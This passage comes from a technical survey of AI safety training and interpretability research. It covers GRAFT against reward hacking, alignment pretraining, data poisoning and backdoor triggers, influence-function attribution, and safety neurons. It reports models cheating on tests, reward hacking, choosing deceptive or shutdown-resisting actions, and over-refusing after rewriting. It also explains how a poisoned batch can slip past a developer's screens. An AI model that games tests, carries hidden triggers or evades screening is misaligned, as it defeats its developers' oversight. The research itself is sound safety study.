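With both adapters in place, the GRAFT model returned empty tests on up to 38 per cent of attempts. Deleting the forget adapter lowered every kind of cheating to nearly zero. On a version of the puzzle that allows no cheating, the model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training, matching the best of the other methods. As a control, the researchers trained the same two adapters without routing and deleted one at the end. That model solved just as many puzzles but cheated on about 22 per cent of attempts, so the drop in cheating came from the routing and not merely from the deletion.

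Ward and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting and preventative steering. Both reduced the cheating without eliminating it, and both left the model worse at the puzzle than GRAFT did. But in a variant where only half of the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT, and it needs no monitor during training and is much easier to set up.

In a larger test, the researchers applied GRAFT to supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-32B on records of other models doing programming tasks, half of which contained reward hacks, and labelled only a fifth of the hacks. They then told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks. The model trained with GRAFT never cheated, while the original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on roughly 30 per cent of the tasks. The GRAFT model also solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on filtered data.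 Without the instruction, most of the models cheated on fewer than about 5 per cent of tasks, which left little difference to measure. Each method had only one training run. The researchers also note that a model that ignores an instruction to cheat is ignoring its user, which a developer may not want.

The setup favours GRAFT in some ways. Ward and colleagues chose tasks in which penalties are known to backfire, and they did not measure how often this happens in real training. Their reinforcement learning monitors were simple rules, while a developer would probably use a language model as the judge. The puzzle also takes a single answer, unlike the long tasks that current models carry out as agents.

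GRAFT can fail if the model comes to cheat on every attempt, because there are then no honest attempts to reinforce. It can also fail if the forget adapter learns only the detected hacks, because deleting the adapter then leaves the others in place. Useful skills may also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is deleted. The anchor answers are supposed to prevent that. Leaving them out made no significant difference on the puzzle, but the model's performance fell to nearly zero on two of the six toy tasks.

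### Adding examples of good behaviour

Google DeepMind's comparison of dropped and replaced answers suggests that a model needs examples of what to do. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, January 2026) supports this on a larger scale. Tice, Radmard and colleagues asked whether models misbehave partly because so much of their training text describes misbehaving AI systems. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI. In the test, the models chose between a well-behaved and a misaligned action in situations involving, for example, deception or shutdown.

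| Training text about AI | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Mostly filtered out | 31 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9 per cent | 6 per cent |

The extra documents were synthetic and made up only about 1 per cent of the training text. The researchers based them on the same situations as the main questions, with about 2,800 documents for each, so recall could explain part of the drop from 45 to 9 per cent. The held-out questions are better evidence because no documents covered them.

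The difference also persisted after later training. All the models went through the same post-training, and the researchers told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model with the good examples then chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on unchanged text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, so a developer could try this on an existing base model. Average scores across seven tests of ability fell by at most 4 percentage points. But the questions measure which of two written actions a model picks, and a model that picks the right one may act differently when it has real tools.

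After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on unchanged text. This result is hard to interpret, but Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier for later training to target. This fits the earlier finding that filtering works poorly against toxic language, and it is another reason to add good examples rather than delete bad ones.

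### When good data makes poisoned data worse

Adding good examples to the training data can leave a model that still misbehaves on certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when the prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90 per cent insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but asking for the answer as code raised this to 25 per cent. Training first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations also left misbehaviour that this kind of prompt could trigger.

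In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which bad examples were harmless until the researchers added good ones. They told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. A student trained on these sequences never answered in German. After they added 100,000 sequences that an ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training on the 5,000 sequences alone did not have this effect.

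A simple regression model offers an explanation. Let w_task be how strongly the student links German with number sequences, and w_trigger how strongly it links German with the name Michael. Every poisoned example contains both, so those examples require only that:

w_task + w_trigger = 1

Many pairs of values satisfy this, and Clarke and colleagues argue that training tends to put most of the weight on the task. An ordinary question from Michael contains no number sequence, so the student answers in English. The clean examples contain the task without the name or any German influence, which requires w_task = 0. This leaves w_trigger = 1, so the name alone now makes the student answer in German.

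The effect is not limited to subliminal learning. When Clarke and colleagues trained models on examples of reward hacking with an inoculation prompt, adding clean answers with a normal prompt raised the rate of misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent. In an image classifier trained on mislabelled digits marked with a white patch, adding correctly labelled digits without the patch raised the rate at which the patch fooled it on other digits from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent. The clean data had the strongest effect when it closely matched the poisoned data in task and format, and a careful developer would choose clean data that matched in this way. Removing the name from the German experiment eliminated the effect, and so did using too few poisoned examples.

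Harmful training data can therefore pass a developer's safety screens. Even if the developer trained a small model on each new batch of data and tested the model's behaviour before using the batch, the 5,000 number sequences would pass, because the backdoor forms only when they are mixed with the rest of the training data.

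## Tracing a behaviour to the training examples that caused it

A developer may notice an unwanted behaviour only after training a model on hundreds of thousands of examples. Training data attribution scores each example by how much it contributed to the behaviour, so the developer knows where to look first. The best-known score is the influence function, a method from statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017. It estimates how the model would have differed if a given example had been left out, without retraining the model.

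### How an influence function works

Let J(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, and suppose that training has found the weights θ that minimize it. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training would minimize:

J(θ) + εL(z, θ)

At a minimum the gradient is zero. The old weights made ∇J zero, but the new term adds ε∇L(z), so the weights have to shift by some amount Δθ to cancel it. The Hessian H, a table of the second derivatives of J, describes how fast the gradient changes as the weights move. A small shift Δθ changes ∇J by HΔθ, which gives:

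HΔθ + ε∇L(z) = 0, so Δθ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z)

The inverse Hessian H⁻¹ makes the shift larger where the loss surface is flat and smaller where it curves sharply. The last step turns the shift in the weights into a change in behaviour. Let f(θ) be any number that measures the behaviour and changes smoothly with the weights, such as the log-probability of a harmful answer. Then Δf ≈ ∇f·Δθ, and dividing by ε gives the influence of z on f:

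influence = −∇fᵀH⁻¹∇L(z)

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. If an example's influence is positive, giving it more weight is predicted to strengthen the behaviour. Each of the n training examples has a weight of 1/n in the average loss, so removing one corresponds to ε = −1/n.

Take a model with a single weight θ and the training data 1, 2 and 6. The loss on a number x is ½(x − θ)², so the best θ is the mean, 3. For the training example 6, the gradient θ − x is −3. The Hessian is 1, because the gradient rises by 1 whenever θ does. The formula gives Δθ = −ε × 1 × (−3) = 3ε. Removing the 6 means ε = −1/3, so the estimate is that θ falls by 1, to 2. Retraining without the 6 would give the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5.

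The formula is nearly exact when ε is tiny. The exact solution is θ = (3 + 6ε) ÷ (1 + ε), so ε = −0.01 gives 2.9697, while the formula predicts 2.97. But removing the 6 completely also removes a third of the curvature, and the formula uses the curvature from before the removal. Replacing the Hessian of 1 with 2/3 gives the correct fall in θ, which is 1.5. The error is smaller when a single example is removed from a large dataset, but developers usually remove many at once. In this model, removing a fifth of the data moves θ by 25 per cent more than the formula predicts.

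Here the formula at least gets the direction right. In a language model, the curvature changes as the weights move, the removed examples may have taught overlapping things, and retraining from a different random start gives a somewhat different model. The only reliable check is to remove the examples, train again, and compare the result with a model trained without the same number of randomly chosen examples. This can take a lot of compute. The retraining in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

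### Approximations for large models

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries, one for each pair of weights, so it is too large to store or invert. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) compares three approximations. GradSim replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, so the score only measures how similar two gradients are. TrackStar estimates the curvature from compressed gradients. K-FAC builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, that takes about 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion. EK-FAC refines K-FAC with a correction that requires another pass over the data.

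Even an exact calculation would rest on the assumption that training reached a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. But developers usually stop training language models before that point, and the loss surface often has directions that are flat or curve downwards.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested what influence scores pick up by training pairs of small models, one on all the data and one without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Comparing the two models showed whether those sentences had taught the pattern or fact. The examples with high influence were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. Anthropic's *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) had already found that an example's influence fell to almost nothing when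 its key phrases came in the opposite order.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. EK-FAC found the right document 70 per cent of the time when each fact had one document, but when each fact had 50, only 45 per cent of its top 50 results were correct. Another approximation, TRAK, fell from about 90 per cent to below 10 per cent. A keyword search did well throughout, because each invented function had a distinctive name.

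Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. For each token, the gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. A token predicted with 99 per cent confidence contributes very little, even if it states the fact. The remaining signal comes from a few tokens, and averaging over the whole document dilutes it. They switched to a loss without this factor and averaged only each document's highest-scoring tokens, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods.

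### Using a direction as the target

Developers rarely want to explain one particular answer. In an experiment by Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Kowal and colleagues therefore replaced the target f with the activation along a direction v for the trait they wanted to explain:

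f(θ) = v·h(x)

The rest of the formula stays the same. For the revenge question, the new target pointed to examples about crime, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with four fine-tuning datasets: extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong answers to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. On every dataset, removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the model's "evil" score, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions.

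Training on only the 10 to 20 per cent of examples with the highest scores could produce a more harmful model than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset had an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and the model trained on the selected examples scored about ten times higher. A small group of harmful examples can therefore do more damage on its own than the dataset's average suggests, although part of the increase may come from removing the harmless half of the data.

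Concept Influence is as slow as an ordinary influence function, so Kowal and colleagues also derived two cheap approximations. Both drop the Hessian and the gradients with respect to the weights. Projection difference, which comes from the work on persona vectors, compares the activations on the training answer with those on the answer the model would have given itself. The vector filter uses only the training answer:

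projection difference = v·(h_training answer − h_own answer)

vector filter = v·h_training answer

If v·h is 3 for a training answer and 2.9 for the model's own answer, the vector filter gives the example a high score of 3, although the model can learn little from it. Projection difference subtracts the second value from the first and gives a score of 0.1.

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
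|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Ordinary influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The times for the two slow methods do not include computing the inverse Hessian. The fast methods worked well when the training examples resembled the behaviour, as with extreme opinions. They did much worse on the maths dataset, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum does not resemble evil behaviour, so the model's activations on it reveal little about what training on it will do.

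Harmful examples are often easier to recognize in ordinary chat data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OASST1, a public set of conversations, about 2 to 3 per cent of them toxic. Training on all of it raised the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 and the instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on only the 5 per cent that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The vector filter was the best method on this dataset and needed the least compute, although the differences in harm were small.

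### Which bad advice does the most damage?

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) used datasets that contained only bad advice, to avoid the complication of harmless examples. After training on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 45 per cent of the time.

The influence formula needs a target with a gradient, and a judge's score for an answer doesn't have one. The study used the open-source attribution library *Bergson* (2026), which weights the gradients of several answers by their scores. Paulo and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and subtracted each question's average score from the scores of its answers. The target therefore captures how misaligned answers differ from aligned ones, rather than what they share, such as being in English.

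They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model, 12 times for each way of choosing which to remove. Removing random examples made almost no difference. Removing the most influential lowered the rate of misaligned answers to about 40 per cent, and removing the least influential raised it to almost 55 per cent. Choosing examples with WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is, had much less effect. Removing the examples it rated most harmful did not significantly change the rate, and removing the least harmful raised it only to about 47 per cent.

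Training on small selections produced larger differences. One selection of 5 per cent of the data gave a misalignment rate of up to 60 per cent, and another gave only 20 per cent. But the model may learn little of anything from some of the low-influence examples. Training on only the fifth with the lowest influence also reduced bad advice on the original topic, from about 95 to just under 80 per cent.

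Paulo and colleagues could not say what makes an example influential. They had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, vulnerability of the user, subtlety and overconfidence. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlation was only moderate. Selecting examples by these ratings also changed the model less than selecting them by influence.

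The rankings also differed between models. Scores from separate training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. OLMo's own scores generally worked better for retraining it than scores from other models did. A developer therefore can't count on a ranking from a cheaper model or on a published list of dangerous examples.

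### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

Once a developer has ranked the training examples, deleting the top ones may be less effective than changing them in other ways. Luo and colleagues used influence functions to find the examples that mattered most for abstention, which is when a model declines to answer an unanswerable question. In four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they selected 2.5 per cent of the fine-tuning data and tried deleting the examples, doubling their weight, or keeping the prompts and rewriting the answers.

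Deleting or upweighting the examples chosen by influence had small, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, that were not reliably larger than those of making the same change to random examples. Rewriting the chosen examples' answers as abstentions consistently made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as direct answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples. Ranking by influence thus helped choose which examples to rewrite, although the influence formula predicts only the effect of changing an example's weight.

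They also selected examples whose activations pointed most strongly in the direction for unanswerable questions. Rewriting these as abstentions worked less well, probably because many of them were abstentions already. The influence ranking picked out more examples with relevant prompts and answers that could still be changed to abstentions.

They repeated the comparison on OLMo2-7B for refusing harmful requests. The scores below come from one set of harmful prompts and from XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Higher scores are better on both.

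| Change to the training data | Harmful prompts | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.516 |
| Delete examples that should weaken refusal | 0.784 | 0.516 |
| Delete random examples | 0.763 | 0.600 |
| Upweight examples that should strengthen refusal | 0.779 | 0.536 |
| Upweight random examples | 0.793 | 0.524 |
| Rewrite examples that should strengthen refusal | 0.880 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random examples | 0.795 | 0.504 |

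Rewriting the selected examples was the only change in the table that clearly improved safety, but it halved the score on XSTest because the model had learned to refuse too much. Rewriting worked better than deletion, which agrees with Google DeepMind's results on Gemini's date confusion. Developers who rewrite examples should include some in which the right response to an alarming prompt is to help.

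### Probe-based attribution

Attribution methods can also compare activations directly, without estimating a gradient for every example. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a behaviour that arose naturally in OLMo 2 7B. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused certain harmful requests. The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one accepted and one rejected. After DPO, the model answered those requests if the prompt also included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

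The method has three steps:

1. On 150 prompts that show the behaviour, average the activations over the answer given after DPO and subtract the average for the answer given before it. The mean of these differences is the probe vector.
2. For each training pair, subtract the average activations on the rejected answer from those on the accepted one.
3. Rank the pairs by cosine similarity to the probe vector, which is high when the two point the same way.

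The earlier model computes all the activations. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with an explicit or offensive request and the rejected one refused, so the labels often looked reversed. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced the harmful behaviour by 63 per cent, without lowering performance on maths, instruction following or XSTest. Swapping the two labels instead reduced it by 78 per cent, with a small loss in maths. The answers came from twenty language models, and removing the data from the four worst reduced the behaviour by 84 per cent.

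Once Goodfire had built the probe vector, ranking the dataset with it cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model that read every answer. The probe did best overall, although the other two did better when Goodfire removed only a small number of pairs. The task suited the probe, because Goodfire had models from before and after the behaviour appeared, and the behaviour was plainly visible in the training pairs.

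### Online reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples during training by attempting prompts, and each attempt is called a rollout. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) introduces BehaviorTrace, a test of whether attribution can find the rollouts that caused a behaviour.

Nautiyal fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on ten examples that linked the nonsense word "frobnitz" to "QZXBT", then trained it for 1,000 steps with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several rollouts on the same prompt. In the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched experiment, retraining without the rewarded rollouts lowered the rate of "QZXBT" by 15 to 35 percentage points. Leaving out the same number of random rollouts did not change the rate, so the rewarded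 rollouts were a cause of the behaviour.

The attribution methods did about as well as ranking rollouts by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the behaviour. About 40 per cent of the rollouts that the methods ranked highest were correct, compared with 9 per cent by chance. GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all earn the same reward, and the bonus created differences in reward, so the steps with a bonus had larger gradients. Within those first 200 steps, no method did much better than chance, because this test gave all the rollouts in a step the same gradient.

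Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each rollout in a new set. By then, the model used "QZXBT" in 82 to 93 per cent of its answers. Ranking the rollouts by the probability the model assigned them worked at least as well as any gradient method. After correcting for this probability, the main method ranked a rollout with "QZXBT" above one without it 49, 62 and 63 per cent of the time in three training runs, where guessing gives 50. With new rollouts from the second run's model, the result fell from 62 to 53 per cent, which is indistinguishable from guessing. A researcher with only one run could therefore have concluded either that the method worked or that it failed.

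The gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone did point in the expected direction in all three runs. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that the evidence is in a few tokens and gets lost in a whole-document score. We don't know whether isolating tokens this way would help with flattery, which can be spread over an entire answer. The test covers one small model, one algorithm and one nonsense word, so attribution could still work elsewhere in reinforcement learning.

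Influence scores can still help choose data for reinforcement learning. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) dropped every rollout whose gradient pointed away from the gradient on a set of human-preferred answers. This improved results on maths, physics and social reasoning. Such filtering works if the scores are right on average, but finding the cause of a behaviour requires them to be right about particular rollouts.

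### When does tracing lead to a repair?

Even in supervised fine-tuning, there may be no small group of examples that caused a behaviour. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples and looked at seven habits, such as presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples using probes, activations, EK-FAC and a language model as judge. Removing the top 10 per cent was generally no better than removing random examples, except for refusal. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet the model used such phrases just as often after filtering.

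Training on coding problems alone brought out most of the same habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them in an earlier stage and that almost any chat data brings them out. If so, the highest-ranked examples are not especially responsible for the habits. Rosser and Lee also found that removing all bold formatting from the data did not make the model use less of it, but a reader commented on their post that a quick replication did find an effect.

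The same methods did much better when Rosser and Lee planted a cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, removed half of the data and retrained:

| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0 per cent | 18.7 per cent |
| Random | 50 per cent | 13.9 per cent |
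| EK-FAC | 71 per cent | 12.2 per cent |
| Activations | 68 per cent | 6.1 per cent |
| Probe | 76 per cent | 2.7 per cent |
| Language model as judge | 97 per cent | 0 per cent |

The judge performed best because risky financial advice is easy to recognize. The activation-based method removed slightly fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but left half as much misalignment, which is further evidence that some bad examples contribute more to misalignment than others.

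Gradients have an advantage when the harmful examples look harmless. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 chips. They saved time by leaving out the Hessian and using only the last four blocks of the model. They removed the 20 per cent of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. Training on the rest cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak by up to 22 per cent and mostly preserved the models' abilities. Filtering with a language model as judge reduced the success rate by less. The removed examples included failed uses of tools and arithmetic word problems. Nobody has shown that either type weakens safety, so it is unclear why removing the examples helped.

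Tracing is therefore most likely to lead to a fix when the behaviour first appears in the stage being examined, a limited part of that stage's data teaches it, and the developer can afford to retrain. Goodfire's case met all three conditions. When the behaviour comes from an earlier stage, or the evidence comes from a single reinforcement learning run, ranking the training examples gives the developer some to read but little reason to delete them. Rewriting a few thousand answers and retraining a small adapter is an inexpensive next test, and it can work even when deleting examples does not.

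Outsiders should be equally careful with a developer's claim about what caused a behaviour. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report only the one that supports the claim they prefer. So an auditor should ask to see the retrained model and the random-removal control as well as the ranking.

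## Finding which neurons or directions carry a behaviour

Developers can use training data attribution to look for the data that caused a behaviour. They can also search the finished model for the neurons or directions that produce the behaviour, even without access to the training data. Researchers have found small groups of neurons, and single directions, that control whether a model refuses harmful requests. They disagree about whether neurons or directions are the better unit to study, and about whether safety as a whole is located in a particular part of a model.

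### Contrast, rank and test

The search usually starts with two sets of inputs that differ in the behaviour and in as little else as possible. The difference between the average activations on the two sets is already a candidate direction. To find neurons, the developer has to score and rank them, and a model with 8 billion parameters can have over 450,000.

Real inputs seldom differ in only one way. Harmful prompts mention weapons more often than harmless ones, so a neuron that responds to the word "bomb" can rank highly without having any effect on refusals. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, tries to avoid this by labelling examples according to what the model did. It compares harmful requests that the model refused with harmless requests that it answered, but these still differ in content. Comparing refused and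 answered harmful requests would better isolate refusal, though a well-trained model may answer too few harmful requests for the comparison.

Another option is to compare two models on the same text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, took a model before and after safety training, ran both versions on the same prompts and answers, and gave each neuron a change score:

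change score = √(mean of (activation after − activation before)²)

If a neuron's activations on three tokens are 1, 2 and 0 before safety training and 1, 5 and 4 after it, the differences are 0, 3 and 4, and the score is √(25/3), or about 2.9.

Neurons can also be ranked without a contrast. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the slope of the top prediction's log-probability with respect to that activation. An activation of 2 and a slope of 0.3 give a score of 0.6, a rough estimate of how much the log-probability would fall if the neuron were switched off.

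These scores only identify candidates. To find out whether a candidate causes the behaviour, the developer has to change it and keep everything else the same. Ablation switches off the neuron or removes the direction. Activation patching copies in the activation from a different run or a different model. Chen and colleagues needed to test whole answers, so they repeated the patching for every token. Each time, they ran the safety-trained model and saved the activations of the chosen neurons. They then ran the other model with those values copied in and added the token it predicted to the text.

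Such tests also need controls. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn of the same problem in language models. Many popular methods, including some causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. Repeating the test on randomly chosen components is a simple safeguard. When Chen and colleagues copied the same number of random neurons per layer, safety did not improve.

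### Necessary and sufficient components

Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal is at least 2, and three neurons each add 2 to that signal. Any one of them is sufficient, but none is necessary, because the other two still supply 4 when it is off. If the model needed a signal of 6 to refuse, each neuron would be necessary and none would be sufficient. Ablation, which switches a component off, tests whether it is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, the developer copies it into a model that lacks the behaviour, or keeps it and switches off the other components.

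Shilov and colleagues ran both tests on groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They measured the effect by KL divergence, which compares the model's probabilities p before the change with its probabilities q after it:

KL = Σ p log(p ÷ q)

The divergence is zero if nothing changes. If the probabilities of two tokens go from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.51. The researchers called a group necessary if removing it gave a divergence of at least 0.7. They called it sufficient if the divergence stayed at or below 0.2 when they kept the group and switched off nearly all the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers. They also checked that those layers mattered for the prediction, since otherwise any group would pass as sufficient.

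Each group consists of neurons that were often important on the same prompts, in a set of ten million. One group has six neurons in six different layers and makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Without it, the model continued "Diagnostic services play an" with "crucial" instead of "essential". On a random sample of prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Switching off all but ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers gave only 0.053. The ten were the original six and four from a group that ranks among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts. The attention layers and the other 26 feed-forward layers were still working normally, so the six neurons are sufficient only within their own layers.

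Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage, so a developer who tested them one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. Other neurons can also take over when some are ablated. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* therefore alternates between searching and ablating, to find these backup neurons in later rounds. A developer who switches off the neurons behind an unwanted behaviour and sees no improvement may have found the right neurons but missed their backups.

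Most predictions can't be explained this neatly. With groups of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3 per cent. The groups they describe handle grammar, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic, which are much simpler than deciding whether a request is harmful.

### Why researchers turned from neurons to directions

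Early studies of individual neurons were discouraging. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI found that only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space with n dimensions can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but when n is in the thousands, it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular.

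A simple example represents three concepts in two dimensions. Their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spaced evenly around a circle. If only the first concept is present, the activation is (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so the next layer detects only the first concept. If the first two concepts are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The layer still detects the right two concepts, but at half strength. Superposition therefore works best when concepts rarely occur together. Someone who studied only the first coordinate would see it change with all three concepts and might call it polysemantic.

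Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. If two neurons represent two concepts with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both concepts because neither direction lines up with a single neuron. This is not superposition, which requires more concepts than neurons.

If concepts are directions, researchers need a way to find them without knowing in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning a large dictionary of directions, of which only a few should be active at a time:

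f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), then ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here h is the model's activation vector, f says how strongly each dictionary direction is active, and ĥ is the reconstruction. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, the second penalizes using many directions, and λ sets the balance between them. In 2024, Anthropic used this method on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models, and found directions for famous people, countries and patterns in computer code. Many of them responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, and activating them changed what the model wrote.

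The reconstruction leaves out a lot. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing a single layer's activations with the reconstruction usually makes a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. A researcher who studies the dictionary may therefore miss something the model uses. The dictionary also has to be trained separately for each model, while the neurons are already there.

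### The renewed case for neurons

Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that he and other researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find some of the original polysemantic neurons. He now attributes most of what looked confusing in the old image model to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools. When he trained versions of the same size on the same data but with a better architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

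Cammarata offers another explanation for neurons that seem to do several jobs. He thinks a neuron starts with one pattern and branches out to related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". The final combination looks arbitrary unless you know how it developed. Neurons in current models can have positive or negative activations, and each sign is called a pole. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related ones. He admits that these percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations to include.

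Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed with measurements on a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On each token, they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the experts the router had chosen, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also predict strong activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions undid 73 per cent of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

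The 2.9 per cent figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because even a small rise in loss can undo a good deal of training. It also comes from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same limit. In all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

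| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The largest Gemma model needed 21.5 per cent of its neurons, compared with about 8 per cent of the expert neurons in Goodfire's test. Goodfire left one block of neurons, which processes every token, untouched. If that block is included, the model in Goodfire's test keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. These results give both sides some support, because most neurons hardly matter on any given token, but a person can't read 286,000 of them to explain one word.

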